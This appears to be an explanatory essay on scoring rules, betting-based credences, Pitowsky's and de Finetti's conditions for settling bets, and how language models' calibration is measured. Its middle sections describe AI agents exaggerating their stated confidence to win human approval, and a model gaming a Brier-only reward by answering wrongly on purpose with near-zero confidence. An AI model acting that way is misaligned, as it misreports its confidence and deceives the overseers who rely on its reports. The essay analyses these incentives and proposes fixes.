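Each ticket is worth 70p to this forecaster. If they report 90%, they must buy the tickets priced at 75p and 85p, on which they expect to lose 5p and 15p. If they report 50%, they miss the tickets priced at 55p and 65p, on which they would have expected to gain 15p and 5p.

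Now let there be a ticket at every price t between 0 and 1, each of them tiny, and let y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. The total profit from a report of q is

$$\int_0^q (y-t)\,dt = qy - \frac{q^2}{2} = \frac{y}{2} - \frac{(q-y)^2}{2}$$

The last step holds because y² = y when y is 0 or 1. The forecaster cannot affect y/2, and the rest is minus half the Brier score, so minimising the Brier score is the same problem as buying the right tickets.

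A single bet can replace the full set of tickets. Levinstein describes a bet whose price is drawn at random, with every price equally likely, and shows that the Brier score is the right measure of what a credence is worth to a person facing that bet. This also removes the weakness in de Finetti's game, because nobody chooses a side and the price doesn't depend on the forecaster's report.

Some prediction markets use the same equivalence. In a market scoring rule, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* credits to Hanson (2003), traders report probabilities in turn, and each receives their own score minus the previous trader's. A trader who moves the market from 50% to 70% has in effect bought the tickets with prices between 50p and 70p.

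### Every proper rule is a weighted set of bets

Many ordinary decisions are equivalent to buying tickets. In Levinstein's example, Alice loses 1 unit if she carries an umbrella and it rains, and 2 if she carries it and it stays dry. Without the umbrella, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Taking it therefore leaves her 3 units better off if it rains and 2 worse off if it stays dry, the same as buying five tickets that cost 0.4 each and pay 1 if it rains. She should take the umbrella if her credence in rain is above 0.4. We can't tell from this one decision whether her credence is 0.5 or 0.9, because she would take the umbrella in both cases. A scoring rule built from this decision alone is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

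Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that, apart from technical exceptions, all proper rules for yes-or-no events are collections of such decisions. Give the ticket at price t a weight w(t), which can't be negative. If the event occurs, the forecaster has missed a gain of 1 − t on every ticket priced above q. If it doesn't occur, they have lost t on every ticket priced below q. The losses are

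$$L_1(q) = \int_q^1 (1-t)\,w(t)\,dt, \qquad L_0(q) = \int_0^q t\,w(t)\,dt$$

A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − q)² and q², the Brier score. The weight 1/(t(1 − t)) gives −ln q and −ln(1 − q), the logarithmic loss. This weight grows without limit near 0 and 1, which is why the penalty for being certain and wrong is unlimited. The rule is strictly proper if every range of prices, however narrow, has some weight.

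An earlier theorem by Savage (1971), which Gneiting and Raftery state rigorously, describes the same rules with a curve. For a fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in the forecaster's credence. If the Brier score is negated so that higher is better, the honest forecaster's expected score is G(p) = −p(1 − p), a curve that bends upwards. The line for each report q touches this curve at p = q and lies below it everywhere else. At a credence of 0.7, the curve is at −0.21 and the line for a report of 0.9 is at −0.25, so the forecaster loses 0.04 in expected score by exaggerating. Any curve that always bends upwards produces a strictly proper rule, and the weight w in Schervish's theorem measures how sharply it bends (its second derivative).

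The weights give a practical reason to prefer one rule to another. In Levinstein's example, the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% credence in a fire matters a lot to a homeowner deciding whether to buy fire insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million hardly matters. The logarithmic score suits this decision until the probabilities become negligible. Someone deciding whether to cancel a picnic needs to know whether the chance of rain is above or below roughly one half, so the weight should be in the middle. Someone who publishes a language model's probabilities for unknown users can't predict their decisions, so choosing the Brier score's equal weights is a reasonable default.

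### Why an even-odds bet can fail to reveal a credence

If a forecaster maximises expected money, their stake on an even-odds bet doesn't distinguish a credence of 0.51 from one of 0.99. Suppose they start with 1 unit of money, stake a fraction f of it, and have credence p that they will win. They end with 1 + f if they win and 1 − f if they lose, so their expected money is 1 + f(2p − 1). This grows with f whenever p is above one half, so they stake everything at either credence. The bet has only one price, £0.50 for a £1 ticket, and a larger stake just buys more tickets at that price.

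A bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth behaves differently. This bettor chooses f to make p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f) as large as possible. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{1+f} = \frac{1-p}{1-f}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = 2p-1$$

This bettor stakes 40% at a credence of 0.7 and 98% at a credence of 0.99. The stake reveals the credence because the bettor is in effect scored by the logarithmic rule. If they stake as if their credence were q, they end up with 2q after a win and 2(1 − q) after a loss. The logarithm of that wealth is ln 2 plus the logarithmic score for a report of q.

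A researcher who sees only the stakes can't apply this formula safely. A stake of 100% could come from a bettor with logarithmic utility who is certain, or from one who maximises expected winnings and is only 51% sure. When a language model puts all its points on one side of an even-odds bet, the stake is therefore good evidence of which outcome it considers more likely, but gives hardly any indication of its confidence.

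### Paying in lottery tickets

The proofs of propriety assume that the forecaster wants the best expected score. This assumption may not hold when the forecaster is paid in money. Suppose a researcher pays £100 minus £100 times the Brier score, and the forecaster values money by its square root, like the gambler in the discussion of Ramsey. With a credence of 0.7, an honest report pays £91 if the event occurs and £51 if it doesn't. A report of 0.65 pays £87.75 or £57.75. Its average payment is slightly lower, but the two payments are closer together, and this forecaster's best report is about 0.65.

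The standard remedy is to reward the forecaster with a chance of winning a single prize. That chance is 1 minus the Brier score, so the honest report of 0.7 now gives a 91% chance if the event occurs and a 51% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 79%, compared with 78.75% for the report of 0.65. Since the forecaster either gets the prize or doesn't, they should choose the report with the higher chance, however they value money.

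This remedy still assumes that people treat a two-stage lottery, first over the event and then over the prize, as one overall chance. Laboratory experiments with known odds give the remedy some support, but it is harder to test when the odds are people's own credences, because the experimenter cannot know them independently. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) describes a wide gap between theoretical work on elicitation, which stresses the strong auxiliary assumptions elicitation requires, and empirical work. With a language model, as noted earlier, the prize may also provide no incentive.

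### When the forecaster wants a high number

A forecaster may also care about the report for reasons other than its accuracy. A consultant may win more clients by sounding sure, and a language model may get better ratings from users if it does. Suppose that the forecaster receives a bonus of b times q on top of the Brier score. They now maximise

$$bq - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The slope is b − 2(q − p), which is zero at

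$$q = p + \frac{b}{2}$$

With b = 0.2, someone with a credence of 0.7 reports 0.8, because the exaggeration adds 0.02 in bonus and lowers the expected score by only 0.01. Even a very small bonus has this effect, because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, so the bonus outweighs it when the exaggeration is small enough. A researcher who knew b could correct any report below 1.0 by subtracting b/2. But everyone with a credence of 0.9 or more reports 1.0, so no correction can tell them apart.

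*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives this shift for AI agents that state their confidence before they act and gain something when a human approves the action. Under the logarithmic score, the shift is roughly b times p(1 − p), so it shrinks for credences near 0 or 1. The paper also covers approval that depends on a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and approval is worth 0.05 on the Brier scale, an agent with a credence of 0.7 exaggerates, because it loses only (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 by reporting 0.9. An agent with a credence of 0.6 would lose 0.09, so it has no reason to report 0.9. A report of exactly 0.9 could then come from any credence between about 0.68 and 0.9.

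Exaggerated probabilities take many outcomes to detect. Lovén and colleagues give a bound under which about 600 outcomes at the same reported probability are enough to tell an honest report from one inflated by 0.1, with a 5% risk of error either way. The bound is four times as high for an inflation of 0.05.

Contests have a similar effect. Lovén and colleagues cite work on how winner-take-all forecasting competitions encourage extreme forecasts. To top a ranking, a forecaster needs an unusually good score more than a good average, and extreme forecasts make unusually good scores more likely.

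A proper scoring rule also assumes that the forecaster can't affect the event. A language model in a quiz chooses its own answer, and the event is that this answer is correct. Tan and colleagues point out that a model rewarded only by the Brier score might therefore give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near 0%, for a loss near 0. An honest attempt with a 70% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.21. Adding 1 point for a correct answer removes this incentive, because the expected reward for an honest report becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, the chance of being right. Only experiments can show what happens when developers train models on such rewards.

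### Calibration and telling cases apart

An average Brier score mixes two qualities, calibration and the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Sort the N forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. Group k has n_k forecasts at probability f_k, of which a share o_k come true, and ō is the share that come true overall. Then

$$\text{average Brier score} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - o_k)^2 - \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2$$

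The first term is the score of someone who always states the overall rate. The second measures miscalibration and makes the score worse. The last, which meteorologists call resolution, improves the score when the groups differ in how often their claims are true.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 90% to 50 claims, of which 40 are true, and 30% to another 50, of which 20 are true. Overall, 60% of the claims are true.

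| Part | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always stating 60% | 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Miscalibration | half of (0.9 − 0.8)² plus half of (0.3 − 0.4)² | +0.01 |
| Resolution | half of (0.8 − 0.6)² plus half of (0.4 − 0.6)² | −0.04 |
| Average Brier score | | 0.21 |

If the forecaster replaced 90% with 80% and 30% with 40%, the score would fall from 0.21 to 0.20. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses such comparisons to define the parts of the score. Miscalibration is how much recalibrating would lower the score, here 0.21 − 0.20. Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant forecast, here 0.24 − 0.20.

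Brier reported 85 rain forecasts in which it rained only half the time when the forecaster had given a probability of 80% or more. A colleague with these records could improve the calibration of later forecasts by reading "80% or more" as 50%. Zhu and Ebert stress that no such correction improves resolution. If it rains equally often after high and low forecasts, relabelling them doesn't help anyone predict which days will be wet.

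A Brier score therefore measures more than calibration, so ffrench-Constant and colleagues are mistaken to treat the model with the lowest score as the best calibrated. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says 90% scores 0.09, while one that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% scores 0.24, though both are perfectly calibrated. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Models that answer the same questions but rate their own answers don't meet this condition, because each model is predicting a different event, namely whether its own answer is right.

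ffrench-Constant and colleagues also gave their 200 questions to one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each. The volunteer got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the 0.103 of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which got 82.7% right. If each had given their overall success rate as the probability for every answer, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer's actual probabilities improved on that score by about 0.10, and Gemini's by only 0.04. So on this test, much of Gemini's good score came from knowing more answers, while the volunteer was better at judging which answers to doubt. However, one person is a small sample, and some of the questions were obviously unanswerable, which makes it easier to know when one is guessing.

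## What did Pitowsky require before an event can be bet on?

In *Quantum Mechanics as a Theory of Probability* (2005), Itamar Pitowsky, a philosopher of physics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, required "a viable procedure to determine whether the event occurs", so that people can settle a gamble on it without ambiguity. He made this a condition on what counts as an event. Calculating a Brier score also requires knowing the outcome, which is entered as a 1 or a 0.

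Pitowsky's examples of what the condition excludes are past events that left only a partial record or none, and mathematical propositions that the usual axioms can't decide, such as the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. He also uses "fact" to mean a recorded fact, because "only a recordable event can potentially be the object of a gamble".

Suppose that a cook in York ate herring on 4 May 1300 and left no trace of it. In Pitowsky's vocabulary, the meal is neither an event nor a fact. By this he means only that a bettor and a bookmaker can't use the proposition that it took place. He adds that he isn't yet making a claim about reality, so he isn't denying that the cook ate the herring.

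### Betting on measurements that exclude one another

In everyday life, recording one thing rarely prevents anyone from recording another. A clerk in York could have written down both the cook's dinner and the weather. But some measurements on particles are incompatible, which means that nobody can perform both on the same particle in the same state. The best-known example is measuring exact position and exact momentum. Anyone who performs one measurement can't find out what the other would have shown, so a bet on the other can't be settled.

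Pitowsky designed a game for this situation in *Betting on the Outcomes of Measurements* (2002). He calls it a quantum gamble, and it has four stages:

1. Someone prepares a single particle, or other physical system, by a method that everybody knows.
2. The bookmaker announces a finite set of incompatible measurements, and the bettor places bets on the possible outcomes of each.
3. The bookmaker chooses one of the measurements and returns all the money placed on the others.
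4. Someone performs the chosen measurement, and the bettor wins or loses accordingly.

In one of Pitowsky's examples, physicists test the spin of a certain kind of particle along three perpendicular directions at once. The test always gives "zero" for exactly one direction. A physicist can use the directions x, y and z, or turn the apparatus around the z direction and use x′, y′ and z, but can't do both. Suppose the bettor pays 30p for a £1 ticket on "zero along z" in the first test and 50p for a £1 ticket on "zero along x′" in the second. If the bookmaker chooses the first test, he refunds the 50p and only the bet on z goes ahead.

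The bettor's probabilities must follow two rules. First, they must obey the ordinary laws of probability within each measurement, because after the third stage the bettor faces a single bet, like one on a die, to which the usual Dutch book argument applies. Second, an outcome shared by two measurements, such as "zero along z", must have the same probability in both. Pitowsky admits that his argument for the second rule is weaker. A bettor who pays 30p for the outcome in one measurement and 40p in the other never has both bets in play, so a single game can't guarantee a loss. He argues that such a bettor has misunderstood which outcomes are the same.

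Even these modest rules have surprising consequences. One of Pitowsky's games has seven measurements with three possible outcomes each. Eight of the outcomes, x₁ to x₈, each belong to two measurements. Let a be the bettor's probability for x₁ and b the probability for x₈. Since x₁ and x₂ are rival outcomes of one measurement, x₂ has a probability of at most 1 − a. Similarly, x₄ is a rival of x₈ and has at most 1 − b. But x₂, x₄ and x₆ are the three outcomes of another measurement, so their probabilities add up to 1, and

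$$P(x_6) = 1 - P(x_2) - P(x_4) \ge a + b - 1$$

The same reasoning with x₃ and x₅ shows that x₇ also has a probability of at least a + b − 1. Finally, x₆ and x₇ are rivals in a further measurement, so together they can't exceed 1. It follows that 2(a + b − 1) ≤ 1, or

$$a + b \le \tfrac{3}{2}$$

A bettor who is certain of x₁ can therefore give x₈ a probability of at most one half, even though no measurement in the game tests both. This is a form of the uncertainty principle, and Pitowsky derives it without assuming that the bettor knows any physics. If the game includes every possible measurement on a system with at least three distinct outcomes, Andrew Gleason's 1957 theorem implies that the two rules allow only the probabilities of quantum theory.

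### From no record to no fact

Pitowsky describes his approach as initially agnostic about facts that leave no trace, so an outcome that nobody could record might still have been true or false. Later in the 2005 paper, he argues that this position is untenable for incompatible measurements.

His argument concerns pairs of particles that leave a common source in opposite directions. Alice can run one of two yes-or-no tests, A₁ or A₂, on her particle, and Bob can run B₁ or B₂ on his. Suppose that all four tests have definite answers, whichever ones Alice and Bob decide to run. Then put the tests in the order A₂, B₂, A₁, B₁. If the answers at the two ends differ, at least one neighbouring pair along the way must differ too. The two ends therefore can't differ more often than the three neighbouring pairs do in total:

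$$P(A_2 \ne B_1) \le P(A_2 \ne B_2) + P(B_2 \ne A_1) + P(A_1 \ne B_1)$$

Quantum theory predicts that, with suitable particles and tests, each neighbouring pair differs 14.6% of the time and the ends differ 85.4% of the time. The three neighbouring pairs add up to only about 44%, which breaks the inequality. Experiments agree with quantum theory. The inequality is a rearrangement of one that Pitowsky uses, which belongs to a family named after the physicist John Bell. Pitowsky concludes that the four answers don't all exist together, so if Alice runs A₁, "A₂ would have come out yes" is neither true nor false.

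This argument depends on the missing record, the figures from quantum theory, and the assumption that the answer to Alice's test doesn't depend on which test Bob runs. The physicist David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics drops that assumption and keeps definite outcomes. Pitowsky sets such theories aside because he takes standard quantum theory to be complete for the purposes of his paper, although he says it would be dogmatic to insist that it is. He also points out that a follower of Bohm would bet exactly as everyone else does, since under Bohm's theory nobody can know enough about a particle to improve on the standard odds. So bets can't decide between someone who believes in these unrecordable facts and someone who doesn't.

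The cook's dinner does not raise this problem. A neighbour could have watched the cook eat herring and drink ale at the same sitting, and no statistics about medieval meals violate an inequality of this kind. We can suppose without contradiction that every question about the cook's day has a true answer. Nobody can settle a bet on the herring because there is no record, but Pitowsky's argument gives no reason to think that there is no truth about whether the cook ate it.

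His closing remarks on measurement even suggest the opposite. He counts any process in which one physical system leaves a lasting change in another as a recording, including a proton hitting a rock on the dark side of the Moon. By this standard, the herring probably did leave a record for a while, if only in the cook's body. This is hard to reconcile with the demand for a viable procedure, because no bookmaker will ever inspect that rock. Pitowsky seems to need the broad notion of a record to describe the physical world and the narrow one to describe gambling, and the narrow one is relevant to measuring degrees of belief with bets.

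Other philosophers dispute Pitowsky's view of the probabilities, although a bookmaker needs a recorded result before paying anyone, whichever side is right. Pitowsky treats the probabilities as a rational bettor's degrees of belief, and the quantum state, from which physicists calculate them, as a bookkeeping device. Earman and Ruetsche (2020), in *Quantum Mechanics As a Theory of Observables and States*, reply that both are objective matters of physics, and that this helps to explain how physicists can prepare particles in a chosen state. They also point out that in the simplest quantum systems, where a measurement has at most two outcomes, some probabilities obey all the usual laws but match no quantum state, so Pitowsky would need a further rule of rationality to exclude them. *Born's rule as a quantum extension of Bayesian coherence* (2020) defends the subjective side, arguing that someone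 who believes a system is quantum must use the Born rule, quantum theory's rule for probabilities, or be open to a Dutch book.

### De Finetti's events

De Finetti stated this condition before it was used in quantum theory. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni (2014), in *On the logical structure of de Finetti's notion of event*, quote him as saying that the circumstances that would verify or disprove an event "have been fixed in advance". He wanted the parties to a bet to define the unknown quantity so well that they couldn't disagree about its value.

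Berkovitz (2012), in *The World According to de Finetti*, argues that verification was essential to de Finetti's theory. The paper grew out of a seminar paper for a course Pitowsky taught in 1988–89, and Pitowsky had raised the question behind it. On Berkovitz's reading, the rules of coherence have no definite application to events that nobody could verify, so such events have no probabilities, and events that people can verify separately but not together have no joint probability. A follower of de Finetti therefore wouldn't need to study Bell's inequalities before refusing to give a probability to "yes on A₁ and yes on A₂".

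Flaminio and colleagues turn de Finetti's remarks into definitions. They start from what the bettors know now and consider what they could come to know later. A claim is a *fact* if the bettors can already tell whether it is true. It is an *event* if they can't yet tell, but could find out whichever way the truth lies. It is *inaccessible* if they could never find out. Rain in Russell Square, London, provides examples:

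| Claim | Status | Price of a £1 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining there now, and the bettors can see it | fact | £1 |
| It will rain there tomorrow | event | any coherent price from £0 to £1 |
| Exactly a billion raindrops fell there last winter | inaccessible | £0 |
| Some other number of raindrops fell there last winter | inaccessible | £0 |

Both raindrop tickets have to be free because, in this version of the game, the bookmaker keeps the buyer's money if nobody ever settles the claim. Anyone who pays 1p for either ticket is certain to lose that penny. Flaminio and Hosni, in *The epistemic structure of de Finetti's betting problem*, state the general principle that it is irrational to bet on something that may be true if the players will never find out whether it is.

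One of the two raindrop claims must be true, so their probabilities would ordinarily add up to 1, but these prices add up to 0. Flaminio and colleagues accept this and require prices to add up properly only for facts and events. The price is therefore £0 because the buyer is certain not to be paid, and it gives no information about how many raindrops fell. If the bookmaker returned the money, as in the third stage of Pitowsky's game, the buyer would lose nothing at any price.

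Some claims fit none of the three categories, because bettors could learn the answer only if the claim is true, or only if it is false. If a computer program eventually stops, someone can watch it stop, but if it runs forever, no one may ever be able to be sure of that. *Zero-probability and coherent betting*, an earlier paper by the same three logicians, gives a quantum example. A bettor can learn an electron's position or its energy, but not both. A bet that the electron has a certain position and a certain energy can lose if the position turns out to be wrong, but it can never win. Its price must therefore be zero, although a bet on the position or the energy alone may have any coherent price.

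These categories depend on who is betting. The same claim can be a fact for someone who has seen the record, an event for someone who could look it up, and inaccessible to someone who has no way to reach the record. Flaminio and colleagues regard this as part of what makes de Finetti's probabilities subjective.

### How workable must the procedure be?

Pitowsky doesn't define "viable", and the word could mean several things. Suppose archaeologists know where the York cook is buried, and two people want to bet on whether the cook ate a lot of seafood. Chemical analysis of bones can give evidence of what someone ate over many years, but not on a particular day.

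On the most generous reading, a procedure is viable if it is possible in principle, even if nobody yet knows how to carry it out. The bet on seafood would then have been acceptable in 1900, before chemists had developed the test. On a stricter reading, people must be able to carry out the procedure with present means, so the bet became acceptable only once the test existed. The test might still be too expensive for a £10 bet, since it requires digging up a skeleton and paying a laboratory. Even with the results, the bettors could disagree about how much seafood is "a lot" unless they had agreed on a threshold beforehand.

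Pitowsky's text supports more than one of these readings. He says that after one measurement, a record of an incompatible outcome is unobtainable "in principle", and the continuum hypothesis is also undecidable in a strong sense. But he also excludes past events with a partial record, which someone might complete by finding a lost document. He keeps his gambles finite partly because it is hard to imagine anyone betting on every possible measurement, which suggests he had in mind games that people could play.

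De Finetti's remarks are also mixed. Berkovitz takes him to require only that people could verify an event in principle, but the phrase "fixed in advance" requires the parties to agree. In *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, Berkovitz quotes de Finetti as asking for experiments that are "at least conceptually feasible", but these experiments measure a person's probability by observing their decisions, rather than check whether the event happened.

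The choice of reading should depend on its purpose. Possibility in principle is enough for a philosopher who wants to know which claims could ever have a betting price. Two people who intend to pay each other need a procedure that they can carry out, can afford and have agreed on. So does a researcher who scores a language model's forecasts. A forecast about the cook's diet may be impossible to score this year but easy next year, after a laboratory publishes its results, even though nothing about the cook has changed.

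### Bets on truth and bets on records

The main objection to making records a condition of belief comes from Ramsey's method, in which the options depend on whether p is true, but no one has to find out whether it is.

Some real choices have this form. For example, a pilot might have one crate of food for a lost hiker, who is in either the north valley or the south valley. The pilot knows that nobody will ever learn which. A crate dropped in the south valley would certainly save the hiker if he is there, but the north valley is rougher, so he would have only a 50% chance of finding a crate there. If the pilot's credence in "north" is p, the chance of saving the hiker is 0.5p for a north drop and 1 − p for a south drop. A pilot who cares only about saving the hiker and chooses the north must therefore have a credence above two thirds. The pilot clearly has a degree of belief about an unrecorded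 fact, and an observer can learn something about that belief from the choice.

Ramsey's argument for coherence also holds without records, since credences in "north" and "south" that added up to 120% would be inconsistent even if no search party ever arrived.

A defender of Pitowsky can reply that nobody can check such a credence by payment. An experimenter who promises £1 "if the cook ate herring" cannot keep the promise without a record of the dinner, and a sensible subject will take this into account. Suppose the subject is 80% sure the cook ate herring, and thinks there is a 10% chance that an accurate account of the dinner will turn up, whatever the cook ate. A ticket that pays £1 if an account turns up and shows herring is worth 0.8 × 0.1 × £1, or 8p. A ticket that pays £1 if the cook ate herring, recorded or not, would be worth 80p, but only a bookmaker who knew the truth without a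 record could honour it. If the experimenter offers the second ticket and the subject treats it as the first, the experimenter will measure a credence of 0.08 instead of 0.8.

Steeger (2017), in *Betting on Quantum Objects*, introduces such a bookmaker, a hypothetical being with perfect knowledge of the quantum system. This extends Dutch book arguments from the results of measurements to the properties of particles before anyone measures them. But even perfect knowledge doesn't always allow the bookmaker to pay all or nothing. Steeger illustrates this with a proof by the physicist Adán Cabello and collaborators, which arranges 18 possible outcomes in nine groups of four, with each outcome in two groups. If measurements simply revealed existing properties, exactly one outcome in each group would be true, giving nine true entries in all. That is impossible, because each true outcome is counted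 twice and the total must therefore be even.

Steeger's bookmaker therefore pays a fraction of the stake equal to the ideal degree of belief for a particle in that state. Steeger proves that, under this arrangement, bettors are safe from a Dutch book exactly when their probabilities follow the Born rule. A bookmaker with perfect knowledge could settle a bet on the cook's dinner in the ordinary way, by paying £1 or nothing.

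Pitowsky and de Finetti are right that people can't settle a bet without a record, and that an experimenter who ignores this may measure the wrong belief. But the lack of a way to measure a belief is poor evidence that the belief doesn't exist. Berkovitz himself argues that de Finetti saw bets as a way of measuring opinions people already have, not as a definition of those opinions. Ramsey's approach makes sense of credences about unrecorded facts and explains how they can guide choices, but we can't use it to check whether the confidence was justified. If a hundred pilots in such cases were each 80% sure of the north valley, nobody could count how many were right.

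## Which claims can be scored, and what does the settlement rule change?

Nobody could count how many of the hundred pilots were right, but for many other claims counting is easy. Researchers and users ask language models about at least eight kinds of claim, which differ in what it would take to settle a bet on them.

| Kind of claim | Example | How to settle a bet on it |
|---|---|---|
| Question with an answer key | David Fincher directed *Fight Club* | Compare the answer with the key |
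| Future event with a named source and date | The Met Office will record rain at Heathrow on 1 March 2027 | Read the source after that date |
| Recorded past event | It rained at Heathrow on 1 March 1987 | Look up the record |
| Past event with a partial record or none | Fire damaged a certain parish church in 1420 | Search, and agree beforehand what happens if nothing turns up |
| Mathematical claim | The trillionth decimal digit of π is 7 | Calculate or prove it, if anyone can |
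| Vague or contested claim | Two countries have made a permanent peace | Define the vague word or appoint a judge |
| Counterfactual | With a stone roof, the church would not have burned | No direct way |
| Event that the forecast can influence | A certain bank will fail this year | Easily, but the forecast may have changed the result |

Even in the easy cases, the bettor has to know exactly what will count as a "yes".

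### Answer keys and written rules

An answer key makes bets easy to settle, but the model is then betting on what the key contains. Suppose one in twenty entries in the key to a true-or-false test is wrong at random. A model that is 98% confident in a claim should assign a probability of 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.93, to the claim being marked true in the key. If it states 98% and is right about 98% of such claims, the researcher will wrongly conclude that it is overconfident by about five percentage points.

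Recorded past events have a different drawback. A model may have read the weather records for 1987 in training, in which case a question about them tests its memory rather than its ability to forecast. That is fine for a researcher studying how far to trust the model's memory. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) avoided this problem by using 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people bet on future events. All of them closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the five models tested. Each prompt contained the question and Kalshi's written rules for settling it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average Brier score of 0.227, slightly better than the 0.24 for always stating 40%, the share of questions that came out "yes". The other four scored between 0.34 and 0.43.

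Some of those bad scores probably come from a misunderstanding about which event the number referred to. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 wrote 50 or more on 299 of the 300 questions. If these had been probabilities of "yes", nearly all its answers should have been "yes", and only about 40% of them would have been right, but 65% were. So the model almost certainly answered "no" many times and then rated its confidence in "no". A correct "no" with a confidence of 95 would then have received a Brier score of 0.90 instead of 0.0025.

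This undermines Nel's conclusion, based mainly on GPT-5.2, that longer reasoning harms calibration. The model was still overconfident, since about 28% of its answers were wrong when it wrote a number above 90. But that is much less serious than the 62-percentage-point gap Nel reports for its most confident forecasts.

### Sold by 31 May, or known to be sold?

A question with a date and a public source can still be read in two ways. In May 2026, users of the betting site Polymarket bet on whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. On 1 June the company reported to the US financial regulator that it had sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that the market nevertheless came out as "No" twice and that traders challenged both decisions.

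Holders of a digital token called UMA vote on disputed Polymarket questions. In the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale, some of them defended "No" by arguing that the announcement came after the deadline, according to Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray*. Polymarket added a clarification to the rules and then settled the question as "No". Two people who had bet on "Yes" sued the company on 3 July, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market*.

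The two sides were betting on different events, a sale by 31 May and public knowledge of a sale by 31 May. A forecaster in mid-May might have put the chance of a sale at 20%, and the chance that the company would announce it in time, if it happened, at 60%. The probability of the second event was then 12%. Someone who thought the question was about the sale itself and answered 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64 if the sale counts, but 0.04 if only an announcement counts. A researcher who asked a model whether Strategy would sell by 31 May, and graded it by Polymarket's verdict, would penalise the model for being confident in a sale that did happen.

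Naming the source more precisely prevents some disputes, but it can also change what forecasters have to predict. Another Polymarket question concerns bitcoins that belong to Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified inventor. Its rules refer to the accounts that Arkham, a company that traces cryptocurrency, labels as Nakamoto's. Forecasters have to predict Arkham's labels as well as Nakamoto's behaviour, because a wrong label could make "Yes" win even if Nakamoto does nothing. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reports that, despite this rule, users had challenged two proposed "Yes" decisions by early December.

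### When only some cases leave a record

When Polymarket settled the market as "No", it treated the lack of a timely announcement as evidence that there was no sale. People who bet on past events must also decide whether a missing record is evidence that the event didn't happen, and that choice can change the fair price a great deal.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.30 that fire damaged a certain parish church in 1420. They think that if there was a fire, there is a 90% chance that the accounts for the repairs survive. If there was no fire, there is a 20% chance that some document shows this, such as an inspector's report on an undamaged building. Any record that survives is accurate. The possibilities have these probabilities:

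| | Record survives | No record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| No fire | 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Under one rule, the bookmaker returns the stake if nobody finds a record, so only the first column matters. The fair price of a £1 ticket on "fire" is then 0.27/0.41, or about 66p, rather than the 30p that would match the credence of 0.30. Under another rule, a missing record counts as "no". The ticket then pays only in the top left cell, so its fair price is 27p, which also differs from the credence.

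To see when they would, let p be the credence in the event, a the chance of a record if it occurred, and b the chance of a record if it didn't. The two prices are

$$\text{called off without a record: } \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b} \qquad\quad \text{silence means no: } pa$$

Unless p is 0 or 1, the first price equals p only if a = b, meaning that a fire and its absence are equally likely to leave a record. The second equals p only if a = 1, meaning that every fire leaves a record. A researcher who knows a and b can correct both prices. Dividing 0.27 by 0.9 gives 0.30. For the called-off bet, dividing the odds of 27 to 14 by 0.9/0.2 gives odds of 3 to 7, which is also a probability of 0.30. But a is the share of all fires that left records, and a researcher can't work it out from the recorded fires alone.

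This matters for question sets built from documented facts, because leaving out the undocumented cases has the same effect as calling off the bets on them. Suppose there are 1,000 churches like this one, and 300 of them had fires. A model that gives each church a 30% chance of having had a fire is perfectly calibrated. But records survive for only 410 of the churches, and 270 of those had fires, which is 66%. A researcher who tests the model on the documented churches will conclude that its probabilities are 36 percentage points too low. If the developer then trains it to say 66%, it will do very well on the test but predict 660 fires among all 1,000 churches instead of 300.

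The test wouldn't reveal this mistake, since it leaves out the other 590 churches. Records can also be biased the other way. People who pay bribes try to leave no trace, so a question set limited to proven bribery and proven innocence could make bribery look too rare. When researchers write false claims to balance a set of true ones, they choose the share of "no" answers themselves. Good calibration on documented facts is therefore evidence of good calibration on similar documented facts, but only weak evidence of it on obscure cases where users can't check the model. Some schemes score reports on such cases against other people's reports, but they need further assumptions.

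### Tickets that pay only on discovery

A ticket that pays £1 if a record shows there was a fire is worth 27p, and one that pays £1 if a record shows there wasn't is worth 14p. Either there was a fire or there wasn't, but the two tickets together are worth only 41p because there is a 59% chance that no record will ever show which.

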